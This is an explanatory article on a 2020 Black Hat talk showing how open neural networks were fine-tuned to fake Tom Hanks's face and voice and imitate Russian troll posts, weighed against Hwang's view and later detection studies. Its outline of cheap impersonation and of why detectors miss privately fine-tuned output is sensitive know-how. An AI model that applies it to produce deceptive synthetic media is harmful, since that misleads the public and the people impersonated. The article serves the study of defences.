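# Philip Tully and Lee Foster on repurposing neural networks to make synthetic media for information operations

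## Who Tully and Foster are and what was in dispute in 2020

*Repurposing Neural Networks to Generate Synthetic Media for Information Operations* is a talk that Philip Tully and Lee Foster of the American security company FireEye gave on 5 August 2020 at Black Hat USA, a large computer security conference held online that year. They published a blog post with the same title that day. They had adapted neural networks that anyone could download for free to produce fake portraits of the actor Tom Hanks, an imitation of his voice, and social media posts in the style of a Russian troll farm. They argued that others could do the same without much expertise or money, and that defenders would have trouble spotting the results.

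An information operation is a covert, organised effort to shift opinion through deceptive accounts, outlets or personas (fabricated online identities). Many writers call this an "influence operation". The best-known case is the Internet Research Agency, the Russian "troll factory" whose staff posed as ordinary Americans on social media around the 2016 presidential election. Rahman, Tully and Foster explained in *Attention is All They Need*, an earlier FireEye study, that such operations had flourished online because they cost little, carry little risk, reach the whole world at once and benefit from platforms that reward whatever spreads.

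Synthetic media is text, images, audio or video made by a machine-learning model. "Deepfake" usually means the part of this that is video or audio of a real person. People faked media long before this software existed. Tully and Foster gave the example of the chief of Stalin's secret police, whom Soviet retouchers removed from an official photograph after his arrest and execution.

Tully was a staff data scientist at FireEye, with a joint doctorate in computer science from the Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm and the University of Edinburgh. His job was to use language and image models to find fraud, platform abuse and security threats. Foster, whose degrees were in political science and in intelligence and international security, ran the FireEye team that tracked states' influence campaigns. Tully had already built an attack tool called SNAP_R. *Weaponizing data science for social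 engineering* (Seymour and Tully, 2016) presented it as a neural network that writes tweets to a chosen person, on topics from that person's own timeline, and includes a phishing link. In tests on 90 Twitter users, its success rate was between 30% and 66%, compared with the 5–14% that earlier studies had reported for mass phishing.

### Fine-tuning and open models

Tully and Foster's argument in the talk depends on how much cheaper it is to adapt a neural network than to make one. A neural network is a program whose output depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights. Training sets the weights by running the program on many examples, which is expensive. Their slides list figures for the three networks they used. Training GPT-2, a text generator from the AI company OpenAI, took more than a week on 32 of Google's specialised AI chips, cost about $43,000 and used 40 gigabytes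 of text. StyleGAN2, a face generator from the chip company Nvidia, took nine days on eight high-end graphics processors. SV2TTS, a voice-cloning system, took about 25 days on four cheaper graphics processors.

A pretrained model is a network that has already gone through this process on a large general dataset and is ready for use or adaptation. Fine-tuning means training it a little further on a small dataset so that it does a narrower job. Tully and Foster compared this to a professional tennis player who takes up badminton and does not have to relearn how to swing a racket. The network's early layers hold generic features and its later layers hold task-specific ones, so whoever fine-tunes the model can freeze the early layers, or change them only slightly, and adjust the rest. Tully and Foster estimated that fine-tuning cost tens of dollars, about the price of renting a graphics processor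 in the cloud for a day.

None of this helps an outsider who cannot get the model's weights. An open model is one whose trained weights anyone can download and run on their own machines, and many existed by 2020. Researchers whose papers were accepted at leading conferences commonly posted the weights, code and detailed instructions on GitHub, a site for sharing software. Other scientists could then reproduce the results and build on them without repeating an expensive training run. Tully and Foster approved of this practice, which they said sped up science and made it easier for beginners to start. Their slides also listed good uses for the kind of impersonation they were warning about, such as helping people with speech disorders and shielding the identity of activists. Their own defensive work relied on this sharing. In the earlier study, Rahman and colleagues had fine-tuned GPT-2 on posts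 from the Internet Research Agency to imitate them, and then fine-tuned it again to recognise them.

OpenAI had been less sure about publishing. In *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) describe how the company released the smallest version of GPT-2 in February 2019 but withheld the larger ones for fear of fake news, impersonation by email and automated abuse. It then released larger versions in stages, ending with the full model nine months after the first release. By then people were using GPT-2 to complete computer code, correct grammar and write poetry, and OpenAI had found little evidence of misuse. Withholding the model had also become less useful, since other groups could build a similar one, and one already had. OpenAI also justified the final release by saying that outsiders could more easily learn to detect the model's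 text if they had its weights.

### The case Tully and Foster made

The slides close with three claims under the heading "Black Hat Sound Bytes". The first is that non-experts can fine-tune models to impersonate people in text, images and audio, and use the results in information operations. The second is that detection, attribution and response are hard when actors can anonymously spread credible fakes made with training data that nobody else has. The third is that the security community "can and should" help AI researchers, policy makers and others limit the misuse of open models.

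Tully and Foster wrote that fine-tuning was not trivial but was not "brain surgery" either, because a model's developers, or volunteers who like it, often post tutorials. Tully told Wired that people with little experience could "do pretty powerful things" with such models. The experiment is better evidence for low cost than for low skill, because the man who generated the fake images of Hanks had a doctorate in computer science and worked with machine learning for a living. Solaiman and colleagues monitored public forums for plans to abuse GPT-2 and found that the people discussing it showed limited technical understanding and rarely did more than talk. They warned that this could change quickly once somebody gave a model an easy interface, as had already happened with face-swapping apps. They also conceded that the most capable actors, such as state agencies, were the hardest for them to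 observe.

A detector is a program that scores how likely it is that a machine made a piece of content, and it usually learns from examples. If a forger fine-tunes a model on a private collection, the defender has no matching examples to train a detector on and may not know the collection exists. Tully and Foster called this a "problematic asymmetry" and supported the claim with a small test, in which a detector did well on ordinary GPT-2 text but clearly worse on posts from their fine-tuned model.

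Outsourcing also makes attribution, or working out who is behind an operation, harder. Marketing firms had begun to sell deepfakes as a service, as Defense One reported in *Deepfakes Are Getting Better, Easier to Make, and Cheaper* (2020), and very few of them had any safeguard to ensure that the person depicted had consented. A government that buys its fakes through a public relations firm needs less in-house expertise and leaves fewer traces leading back to itself. Synthetic interviews would also reduce those traces, because an operator who can fabricate an expert's voice never has to contact the expert and so leaves no email address or phone number for an investigator to follow.

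Tully and Foster argued that fakes do not have to be very good, because people scroll quickly, are used to bad audio and sloppy spelling, and seldom look hard at a profile picture. A fake only has to be "good enough" that some vocal users do not question it. Tully spoke of the "calm before the storm", according to Threatpost (2020), but it would be unfair to call the talk alarmist, since they also warned in their slides against "risk hyperbole" and "disinformation about disinformation". They based their forecast on a cheap experiment and on what Foster's team had begun to see in real operations, and they said that their demonstrations reflected the present moment.

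### Hwang's narrower threat

Tim Hwang had assessed much the same technology a few weeks earlier and was less worried by it. He had been Google's global policy lead on AI and then directed a Harvard–MIT initiative on AI ethics and governance. He explained his reasoning most fully in a May 2020 paper for the NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence in Riga, and gave a second assessment that July for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University.

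In the NATO paper *Deepfakes*, Hwang (2020) noted that political deception campaigns had hardly used the technology, although it existed and was spreading. This was awkward for anyone predicting a flood of deepfakes. Hwang argued that the campaigns gained too little from the technology to cover its cost, because cruder methods, which researchers call "cheapfakes", already worked. One was a video of Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, slowed down to make her seem drunk. Another was a 1978 photograph of a Somali woman, captioned as Ilhan Omar, a member of Congress who was born in 1982. Hwang argued that cheapfakes succeed because people share what fits their beliefs or shows which group they belong to, and a more realistic image adds little to either motive.

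At first, events that autumn supported Hwang's view. On 11 September, Hwang and the disinformation researcher Clint Watts published an opinion article in the Washington Post, *Deepfakes are coming for American democracy. Here's how we can prepare* (Hwang and Watts, 2020). They described two manipulated videos of Joe Biden that a Republican leader in the House and a White House official had shared on a single day in August. Both videos were simple edits, and Hwang and Watts wrote that true deepfakes were not yet playing a major role online. They added that crude fakes have an advantage, because the person who spreads an obvious one can say it was only a joke.

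Hwang's second reason for calm was that the more widely a technique spreads, the easier it becomes to detect automatically. Detectors work best when their makers have many samples from the model they want to catch, and a popular face-swapping app puts many of them online. Platforms can then build automatic detection into how they enforce their rules. In the CSET assessment, Hwang concluded that crudely made deepfakes could be kept "largely at bay".

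Hwang thought the serious danger was a small number of tailored fakes from a well-resourced campaign. Detectors learn the marks of the models in their training data and often miss the output of other models, so a campaign might withhold its fakes until a decisive moment to keep anyone from training a detector on them beforehand. Even moderately resourced campaigns could get the ingredients, but Hwang expected practical limits to constrain them. They have to avoid attribution, and they need time to train a model and enough material on the person they want to imitate. Someone also has to write a believable script and choose a plausible setting, because the model cannot assess either. Investigators can still check a video's origin and look for corroboration, much as they did with older forgeries.

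The two positions overlap considerably. Hwang agreed that tools were getting easier to use and that detectors fail on unfamiliar models, and Tully and Foster agreed that the fakes were imperfect. They differed partly because they covered different media. Hwang's deepfakes are images, audio and video, whereas Tully and Foster deliberately left out video and gave a third of their demonstration to text. Hwang warned that the fuss over deepfakes could distract from conversational programs able to run large numbers of false identities, and so may have been more worried about text than Tully and Foster were.

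The main disagreement is over fine-tuning. Hwang's reassurance depends on a contrast between off-the-shelf models, whose output detectors can learn to recognise, and entirely new ones, which only serious organisations would bother to build. A fine-tuned model is neither, because the forger downloads a publicly available model and trains it further on private data for the price of a day's computing. If detectors often miss the output, people whom Hwang expected to be limited to crude fakes could make tailored ones.

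Fine-tuning also loosens some of Hwang's practical limits. It cuts training time to a day or less. Scarcity of data protects private citizens more than the people an operation would most like to impersonate, because politicians, journalists and celebrities have the most recordings and pictures online, according to the slides. Hwang had made the same observation about leaders and celebrities. The remaining limit is the risk of attribution. Tully and Foster gave a plausible account of outsourcing but did not test it, and a government that fears exposure may still prefer a slowed-down video to anything a contractor could later disclose.

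Two disagreements remained in August 2020. The first, which researchers can measure, was whether defenders can recognise synthetic media from a model that someone has adapted using data the defenders have never seen. The second, which is harder to settle, was whether cheaper fakes change what information operations do and achieve. Tully and Foster expected operators to produce more text, vary the wording more, and do less of the copying and pasting that exposes a network of accounts. Hwang doubted that a shortage of convincing fakes had been holding such operations back.

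## How they made a fake face, a cloned voice and troll-style posts

### The face

StyleGAN2, which produced the Tom Hanks portraits, is a generative adversarial network (GAN), a pair of neural networks that train against each other. The generator turns random numbers into a picture, and the discriminator scores how likely a picture is to be a real photograph. During training, the discriminator gets a mixture of photographs and generated pictures. Training adjusts the discriminator's weights so that it separates the two better, and the generator's weights so that its pictures score higher. The generator never gets a photograph as input and improves only through the discriminator's scores, until it can produce convincing faces of people who don't exist.

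Tero Karras and colleagues at Nvidia described the design in *Analyzing and Improving the Image Quality of StyleGAN* (2019). A small network first converts 512 random numbers into 512 others that encode visual features. The generator then builds the picture from a grid of 4 by 4 points up to 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, doubling the resolution at each stage and using the encoded features throughout. The training set was 70,000 face photographs from the photo-sharing site Flickr, with a wide range of ages, ethnicities and backgrounds.

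As downloaded, StyleGAN2 generates faces of random strangers, which are enough for a fake profile picture but not for impersonating a particular person. Tully and Foster therefore collected a few hundred pictures of Hanks through image search engines, cropped them around the face and continued training the model on them. After less than a day on a single graphics processor (GPU), the model could generate as many new portraits of Hanks as they wanted.

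The portraits reproduced Hanks's brow furrows and grey-green eyes, according to Wired, but at full resolution they had unnatural neck folds and skin textures. At the size of a social media thumbnail, they could easily pass as real. A model fine-tuned on Hanks only makes portraits of Hanks, so each new target would require gathering another set of pictures and running the training again.

### The voice

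Tully and Foster used SV2TTS, a Google system, to clone the voice. Jia, Zhang and colleagues built it from three separately trained networks (*Transfer Learning from Speaker Verification to Multispeaker Text-To-Speech Synthesis*, 2018).

The speaker encoder reduces a few seconds of speech to 256 numbers that characterise the voice. Jia and colleagues trained it to tell whether two recordings came from the same person, so recordings of one speaker get similar numbers whatever the words or background noise. The synthesizer uses those numbers and a written text to produce a spectrogram, a chart of how much energy the speech has at each pitch over time. The vocoder turns the spectrogram into sound. Only the encoder needs a recording of the target. The target can be talking about anything, and the recording doesn't have to be transcribed.

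Tully and Foster loaded a few audio clips of Hanks into the pretrained model on a basic laptop without a GPU. They wrote statements for the voice to read, based on narratives they had seen in real operations. One statement accused a foreign minister of corruption. They aimed for the quality of a mobile phone recording, and admitted that the results were somewhat robotic and showed signs of inauthenticity. They wrote that the timbre was similar to Hanks's "in our subjective view".

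Tully and Foster wrote that they used the model "as a feature extractor", which means that the encoder computed the 256 numbers for Hanks's voice and the model's weights stayed the same. They called this fine-tuning, but fine-tuning changes the weights. Jia and colleagues designed SV2TTS to imitate a new speaker "without updating any model parameters". They contrasted it with an older method that fine-tunes the model for each speaker. That method takes hundreds of rounds of adjustment, and its speech sounds less natural when there are only one or two recordings to learn from.

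The voice model was used unchanged, so a laptop was enough. This also makes the voice demonstration weaker support for Tully and Foster's point about detection. A defender can download the same model and generate as many examples as a detector needs, whereas a fine-tuned face or text model may exist only on the forger's machine.

Jia and colleagues had asked listeners to rate speech from their own version on a scale of 1 to 5. For speakers who were not in the training data, the cloned speech averaged 4.1 to 4.2 for naturalness, compared with 4.4 to 4.5 for real recordings. The clones scored lower for resemblance, at 3.0 to 3.3, when listeners compared them with real recordings of the same person. Two real recordings of one person scored 4.3 to 4.7, and recordings of two different people of the same sex scored about 2, so the clones' scores were roughly halfway between the two. The clones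 had the right pitch but lost some of the speaker's characteristic rhythm and intonation.

These scores probably overstate the quality of the Hanks clone. In their slides, Tully and Foster cited *Real-Time Voice Cloning*, Corentin Jemine's free reimplementation of the system for a master's thesis. They said it was trained on about 8,500 speakers. Google's encoder was trained on 18,000, and Jia and colleagues found that training on more speakers improved the imitation.

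### The troll posts

GPT-2 generates text by predicting the next word. Given the start of a text, it computes a probability for every word that could follow, draws one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. It actually works with pieces of words, so it can handle rare ones. A mechanism called attention sets how much each earlier word counts in the prediction, which lets the model connect words that are far apart. OpenAI trained GPT-2 on more than 8 million web pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted up, so without further training its output is fairly formal and does not look much like an angry tweet.

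The method of adaptation comes from the 2019 study, which Rahman and colleagues carried out during a three-month summer internship at FireEye. They started from four public collections of posts by accounts tied to the Internet Research Agency:

- over 200,000 tweets from NBC News
- over 1.8 million tweets from the news site FiveThirtyEight, of which they used only those by accounts labelled as left-wing trolls, right-wing trolls or fearmongers
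- almost 3 million tweets that Twitter itself had released
- posts and comments from 944 suspected accounts on Reddit.

They sampled English-language posts from the combined collections and used them to fine-tune a version of GPT-2 with 355 million parameters on up to eight GPUs. The model still had to predict the next word, but now in troll posts. Rahman and colleagues added a marker to the end of each post so the model would learn to keep its own posts short.

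The adapted model wrote short, biting posts full of certainty and outrage, with hashtags and emojis at the end, where real users tend to put them. In an example Threatpost reported from the talk, the model continued the opening "It's disgraceful that" with a complaint about American troops in Iraq and Syria.

Rahman and colleagues measured the fit with perplexity, a standard score of how well a model predicts a text. It is the inverse of the geometric average of the probabilities that the model gave to the words that actually came next. A model that gives every correct word a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, and lower is better. The researchers fine-tuned a separate model on each of the three Twitter collections, held back a third of the posts for testing, and tried every model on all three held-back sets. Each model was best at predicting posts from its own collection, and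 the one trained on Twitter's release had the best average.

Fine-tuning had therefore captured the style of each collection, but perplexity does not measure whether a reader would believe a post or whether it makes a point the operator wants to make. Rahman and colleagues went beyond their evidence when they suggested that fine-tuning could spare operators the costly work of learning the culture and mood of the people they target. A model trained on old troll posts reproduces the grievances of 2016, so someone still has to know which grievances matter now.

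For the 2020 talk, Tully and Foster reported using a lighter set-up for the same kind of adaptation, with one GPU running for a few hours. They did not give the model's size.

### What it cost

The table sets the original training figures from Tully and Foster's slides beside what the two of them used.

| Model | Original training | Training data | Adaptation in 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | A week or more on 32 Google TPU v3 chips, about $43,000 | 40 GB | A few hours on one GPU |
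| StyleGAN2 | 9 days on 8 Nvidia V100 GPUs | 2.56 TB | Less than a day on one GPU |
| SV2TTS | About 25 days on 4 Nvidia GTX 1080 Ti GPUs | About 500 GB | A laptop without a GPU |

Wired put the price of fine-tuning at less than $100, in line with Tully and Foster's own estimate of tens of dollars. The slides include a dollar figure for the original training only for GPT-2. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy reconstructed that cost in *Beating GPT-2 for <<$100* as 32 chips running for 168 hours at $8 an hour each, or about $43,000. His figure is for the largest GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters. Rahman and colleagues fine-tuned a version about a quarter of that size, so comparing $43,000 with tens of dollars probably exaggerates the saving.

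Nvidia trained StyleGAN2 for nine days on eight GPUs, or 72 GPU-days. Tully and Foster adapted it in less than one GPU-day, which is less than a seventieth of the computing. The comparison is rough because their pictures were 512 pixels wide, half the width of those in Nvidia's main training run.

The slides also give "51 yrs" for StyleGAN2. Karras and colleagues calculated that a single GPU would have needed about that long to do the computing for their entire research project, including early exploration, runs left out of the paper and preparation of the public release. The final face model accounts for only 0.23 of those years, or about 84 GPU-days, which is a little more than the nine days imply. Karras and colleagues noted that this smaller amount is what would be needed to train the network from scratch on different pictures.

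Anyone training a model from scratch to fake Hanks's face would have run out of photographs before money. Karras and colleagues wrote that their kind of model needed tens of thousands of training pictures, more than many users could get. Fine-tuning reduced this to a few hundred, which may help an impersonator more than the cheaper computing does.

"Tens of dollars" is also the price of renting a machine for one run. Tully and Foster gave no figure for their working time or failed attempts, which can make up most of the expense. In Nvidia's project, about half of the electricity went to early exploration and only 0.5% to training the final face model.

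### What they did not test

Tully and Foster judged the quality of the fakes themselves rather than testing them on an audience, and the only outside opinion came from journalists. In the blog post they presented three portraits, three voice clips and three posts, but didn't report how many worse ones the models produced. That number matters a good deal to an operation that wants volume, because someone has to sort the output if most of it is unusable.

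No novice took part either, so their claim about non-experts remained an inference. The internship behind the 2019 study comes closest to testing it, but an intern working with FireEye's data scientists has help that an ordinary user lacks.

Other researchers have since run the audience tests that this work lacked, though on different fakes. *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits* (2026) surveys earlier work in which people often failed to tell GAN-made faces from real ones and even judged them more trustworthy. Those findings may not apply to the fake Tom Hanks, because most viewers know his face, whereas they have no idea what an invented stranger should look like. For voices, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a study in which people took AI clones for the real speaker in 80% of cases. That is strong evidence about recent systems, but we can learn little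 from it about a 2020 clone that its own makers found robotic.

### The same imitation in 2026

By 2026 an imitator could often skip fine-tuning. The introduction to *Latent-Identity Tuning in Text-to-Image Personalization Models* (2026) explains that image models can make new pictures of a person from one or a few reference photographs. In many of these models, an encoder extracts the features that identify a person and feeds them to an image generator whose weights do not change, much as SV2TTS did for voices. Fine-tuning on a small set of pictures still often gives a high-quality likeness, according to *No Way To Steal My Face* (2026), a study of defences against such imitation, but it takes more computing and is sensitive to its settings.

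Voice cloning already needed only a few seconds of audio in 2018, so the larger change has been in quality. In January 2026, the Chinese company Alibaba released open models that clone a voice from three seconds of speech. Alibaba trained them on more than 5 million hours of recordings, according to the *Qwen3-TTS Technical Report* (2026), whereas Tully and Foster's slides list about 2,500 hours for SV2TTS. In March, the French company Mistral released downloadable weights for a model that also needs three seconds. *Voxtral TTS* (2026) reports that native speakers in blind comparisons preferred the Mistral model's clones to those of a commercial ElevenLabs product 68.4% of the time.

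Voice cloning still works better with a longer, cleaner recording. In tests of *Alania-2* (2026), a Turkish speech system, the cloned voice kept getting closer to the original as the sample grew from 5 seconds to between 20 and 30. Loud background noise in the sample made the model skip 29–49% of the words.

For text, the examples can now go directly in the prompt. In *Assessing Capabilities of Large Language Models in Social Media Analytics* (2026), researchers gave language models a selection of a user's posts, the profile description and follower counts, and asked for new posts in the same style. Fine-tuning is still possible on modest equipment. In *Towards Simulating Social Media Users with LLMs* (2026), researchers fine-tuned three open models to predict how individual users would reply to posts and articles, using a set-up that fits on a single GPU.

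Training a model like GPT-2 from scratch now costs about as much as adapting one did in 2020. In January, Willison (2026) quoted Karpathy as saying that he had beaten GPT-2's score on a standard set of tests after about three hours of training, which cost about $73.

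## Whether defenders can detect the output of fine-tuned models

In their 2020 talk, Tully and Foster reported one small experiment on detection, which covered only text. They used a GPT-2 detector that OpenAI had published. OpenAI built it by fine-tuning RoBERTa, a language model that analyses text but does not generate it, to distinguish GPT-2's output from the web pages GPT-2 was trained on. The detector gives each text a score between 0 and 1, and anything above 0.5 counts as fake. It was over 97% accurate on text from the unmodified GPT-2, with most scores close to 1, but about 78% accurate on troll posts from the fine-tuned model. Random guessing would be 50% accurate.

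The likely cause is distribution shift, a difference between the data a detector was trained on and the data it is used on. This detector had learned the features that distinguish GPT-2's rather formal prose from similar human prose. An angry tweet with three hashtags has few of those features, whether a person or a model wrote it. The scores therefore move away from 1 towards the middle of the scale, and many end up on the wrong side of 0.5.

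This mainly confirmed, on realistic material, what OpenAI had reported a year earlier. OpenAI had put its own detection accuracy in the low to mid-90s percent and warned that fine-tuning the generator reduced it further.

The troll posts were also shorter than ordinary GPT-2 text, and Tully and Foster admitted that they could not separate the effect of length from that of fine-tuning. Solaiman and colleagues found that the detector's accuracy passed 90% only at about 70 words, which is more than fits in most tweets. Some of the 19-point drop would probably have appeared with unmodified GPT-2 text cut to tweet length, but Tully and Foster did not report that comparison.

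The fixed threshold is another weakness, because a detector can rank texts well and still have its cut-off in the wrong place. Researchers measure ranking with the AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a randomly chosen fake scores higher than a randomly chosen real text, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?* (2026), a study of detectors for Kazakh, describes two with an AUC of 0.998 that still flagged 7.6% and 9.9% of human passages at the default threshold of 0.5. Defenders have plenty of real tweets on which to set a better threshold, so 78% may understate what a careful defender could have achieved in 2020.

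### What these accuracies mean on a platform

Even a detector that is 97% accurate performs poorly when fakes are rare. Suppose that 1,000 of 100,000 posts are fake, and that the detector is equally accurate on real and fake posts. It would correctly flag 970 fakes, but it would also flag 2,970 real posts. Both assumptions are illustrative, and the second is needed because Tully and Foster did not report the two kinds of error separately.

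| Accuracy | Fakes flagged | Real posts flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 999 | 99 | 91% |
| 97% | 970 | 2,970 | 25% |
| 78% | 780 | 21,780 | 3% |

With a detector that is 78% accurate, a moderator would have to check about 29 flagged posts to find one fake. This is why OpenAI thought that a working system would need accuracy of at least 99.9%, and that platforms should combine any detector with human judgement and information about where a text came from.

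The year before, FireEye had reported a more encouraging result on a different task. Rahman and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 to separate posts by the Internet Research Agency from harmless ones. People had written the troll posts, so the classifier was detecting the style and subjects of a particular troll farm rather than machine-generated text. It had a high AUC on about 66,000 test posts, but the harmless posts came from verified accounts, which mostly belonged to public figures and organisations. A classifier can score well on that comparison partly by learning how press offices write, and it might then flag posts by ordinary angry voters. Rahman and colleagues expected it to generalise to new posts, but they tested it only on held-out posts from the same sources.

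### The fuller test

Five years later, Dawkins, Fraser and Kiritchenko at the National Research Council Canada repeated the experiment on a much larger scale in *When Detection Fails* (2025). They took 11,000 real tweets on 11 disputed topics, such as abortion, Brexit and the war in Ukraine, all written before March 2022, when few tweets were machine-made. They generated 505,159 posts on the same topics with four models from OpenAI and Meta. They also fine-tuned each model on up to 2,000 unrelated tweets. The fine-tuning cost between 3 cents and $26 and took between ten minutes and three hours.

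The results for GPT-4o, the most capable of the four, were these:

| Who or what judged the posts | Accuracy, unmodified GPT-4o | Accuracy, fine-tuned GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa detector trained on the generator's own posts | 99.9% | 71.6% |
| GPTZero, a commercial detector | 94.5% | 49.4% |
| OpenAI's GPT-2 detector, as downloaded | 38.0% | 51.6% |
| Human readers | 61.2% | 53.9% |

The detector in the first row misclassified more than a quarter of the posts, even though it had labelled examples from the model it was trying to catch, which a real defender would almost never have. Tully and Foster had attributed the difficulty of detection to the defender's lack of matching data. Dawkins and colleagues found that fine-tuning also removes many of the features that distinguish generated posts from human ones. Unmodified GPT-4o wrote longer tweets than people do and used far more emojis,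 but both differences nearly vanished after fine-tuning.

Dawkins and colleagues also tried detectors trained on other models' posts. One trained on unmodified GPT-4o was right 50.5% of the time on the fine-tuned version, which is practically useless. Detectors trained on other fine-tuned models did better, at 60–69%. They concluded that detection is not feasible with these methods when the exact model is private. That seems slightly too strong given their results, because a defender who fine-tunes a few models on tweets can get fairly close to the 72% possible with perfect knowledge. However, their substitute models were trained on the same tweets and given the same prompts as the model being tested, and a real defender would have to guess both.

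Fine-tuning can also make longer passages hard to detect. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) had language models write passages of up to 450 words in the style of well-known authors. Pangram, a commercial detector, flagged 97% of the passages from models that were only prompted, and 3% of those from models fine-tuned on the imitated author's complete works. It flagged none of the human passages. The passages were literary prose, not propaganda, but they were several times longer than the length at which OpenAI's detector had become reliable on GPT-2 output.

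### Judging accounts instead of posts

A moderator usually wants to know whether an account is fake, and can examine many of its posts to find out. Trokhymovych, Baeza-Yates and colleagues (2026) built detectors for this purpose in *Adversarial Creation and Detection of AI-Generated Social Bot Content*. They gave two open models the past messages of real Reddit and Telegram users and a short description of each person, and had the models reply as that person. They trained the detectors on pairs of real and imitated messages in 17 languages.

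Their best detector reached an AUC of about 0.97 on messages of this kind. On single posts from Fox8-23, a collection of tweets that includes posts by real AI-driven bots, the best AUC was 0.72, while existing detectors scored 0.54 to 0.62. When Trokhymovych and colleagues averaged the scores of all of an account's posts, the AUC on Fox8-23 rose to 0.989, and 20 posts per account were enough to reach about 0.97.

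Averaging works because weak signals from individual posts add up while random errors tend to cancel. For example, if a detector were right on 72% of single posts and its errors were independent, a majority vote over 21 posts from one account would be right about 98% of the time. If the detector were right on 50.5% of posts, the same vote would be right only about 52% of the time, because each post would add so little signal.

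This answers Dawkins and colleagues only in part, since Trokhymovych and colleagues prompted their generators rather than fine-tuning them. They reasoned that fine-tuning a model to impersonate people takes too many resources for wide use. The price of 3 cents to $26 makes that hard to accept, at least for an operator who wants one model with a convincing social media style rather than a separate model for each persona. The bots in Fox8-23 were also easy to detect, because researchers had found them through messages in which they revealed themselves, and the collection predates today's models. Neither study tested whether a long run of posts exposes an account that uses a privately fine-tuned model, the case that worried Tully and Foster. An operator can also limit how much each account posts.

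### Detectors go out of date

Detectors lose accuracy even when nobody is trying to evade them. Sandhan, Jaiswal and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust LLM Detectors?*, found that both trained and training-free detectors were brittle on text from unfamiliar models and after simple changes of style.

In *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, Nakajima and Mizuno (2026) tested how well detectors work as new models are released. They had 23 versions of commercial and open models, released between June 2023 and August 2026, rewrite 4,000 scientific abstracts. They set every detector's threshold so that it flagged 1% of human abstracts. Detectors trained only on a company's earlier versions usually worked on the next one, but they caught only 26.6% of the rewrites by GPT-5 and 3.8% of those by Muse-Glimmer, an open model from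 Meta. The detector Pangram labelled 79.8% of the Muse-Glimmer rewrites as fully human and wrongly flagged one of 5,000 human abstracts.

A detector trained on Muse-Glimmer's output caught 97.4% of the model's rewrites. Hwang's expectation that defenders can learn to recognise widely available models therefore holds for text, provided that detectors are retrained whenever a new model appears. This upkeep also leads to errors. When Nakajima and Mizuno ran 23 specialised detectors side by side, the set wrongly flagged about one in eight human abstracts. A single detector trained on all 23 versions rarely flagged human abstracts but missed a third of the Muse-Glimmer rewrites.

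Defenders cannot do this retraining for a model they do not know exists, so privately fine-tuned models remain the harder problem. Tully and Foster argued this too, although their 78% figure was weak evidence for it.

### Faces and voices

Tully and Foster did not run a detector on their portraits or voice clips, so they were extrapolating from text when they applied their claim about evasion to these media. They did describe what gave away the generated profile pictures that FireEye had found in real operations. The pictures were tightly cropped headshots with blurred backgrounds, odd ears, necks and shoulders, half-formed glasses and earrings, and stray hairs where no hair grows. In their slides, they also list misaligned eyes and abnormal teeth, and note that this kind of inspection is hard to scale.

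These clues are specific to one generation of software, and people who learn them may become falsely confident when the next generation no longer makes the same mistakes. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, tested people on images, audio and video from publicly available tools. It reported in *Crossing the Deepfake Rubicon* that they could no longer reliably tell the generated material from the authentic. This fits the recent findings on invented faces and cloned voices described earlier. The test covered only human detection, however, and leaves open how well software can detect the output of a privately fine-tuned image or voice model.

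### Which defences survive a private copy

Tully and Foster listed more than a dozen countermeasures in their slides, and Hwang recommended four in the CSET assessment. Many of these depend on someone other than the forger controlling the model, which is not the case when the forger downloads an open model and fine-tunes it in private.

A watermark is a hidden pattern in a model's output that a matching program can recognise. A company that runs a model on its own servers can add one to everything the model produces, but an operator who has the weights and the code can usually skip that step. Ethics statements and terms of service restrain only the customers of a commercial service. Licences apply to open models, but an operator already hiding from investigators has little reason to obey them.

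To get round this, Hwang proposed marking the training data instead of the output. Earlier research had shown that a dataset can be made "radioactive", so that media produced by a model trained on it are easy to identify. If the public datasets behind popular models were marked this way, everyone who used those models would unknowingly spread the marks. Hwang expected sophisticated actors to respond by collecting their own data. Fine-tuning makes this much easier, because a few hundred private pictures are enough to adapt a public model. Some of the mark from the original training might survive, but a defender could not count on it.

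Hwang also wanted a shared "zoo" of synthetic media, to which platforms and researchers would add fakes as they appeared online. Such a collection would work best for detecting the output of unmodified public models. Dawkins and colleagues found that examples from unmodified models were almost no help in detecting the output of fine-tuned ones, which suggests stocking the zoo with output from models that defenders have fine-tuned themselves. Posts from information operations would also help, but they become available only once an operation is exposed.

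Hwang also recommends distributing detectors widely, which would help journalists check suspicious clips but also let forgers test fakes before posting them. When OpenAI released its GPT-2 detector, Solaiman and colleagues expected it to help research but also to help adversaries evade detection. Hwang's remaining proposal, common standards for reporting progress in generative models, would improve forecasts but would not detect fakes.

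Signed provenance holds up much better because it certifies genuine files and does not depend on how a fake was made. A camera or publisher attaches a cryptographic signature to a file, and later edits are logged in a record anyone can check. If a government signed its minister's speeches, a fake recording would lack the signature. But a missing signature is weak evidence of fakery while most authentic material is unsigned, and the method does almost nothing against a troll post, whose author never claimed to be anyone in particular.

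Platform checks such as limits on new accounts and searches for coordinated behaviour also remain usable, since they do not depend on the wording of a post. Dawkins and colleagues recommend combining text detection with signals such as an account's posting frequency and its links to other accounts. Trokhymovych and colleagues are more pessimistic, writing that older methods based on such signals fail against sophisticated AI-driven bots and that platforms have made the data harder for outsiders to get. The platforms still have the data, so they are better placed than independent researchers to use this defence. Operators also make mistakes unrelated to style, such as leaving prompts in their articles, as the CopyCop network did.

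Education can still teach people to ask where a recording came from and who else has reported it. Teaching them to spot machine-written posts looks futile if readers are right 53.9% of the time. Tully and Foster's warning against exaggeration also matters here, because people who learn to suspect everything may dismiss genuine evidence.

### What became of AB 730

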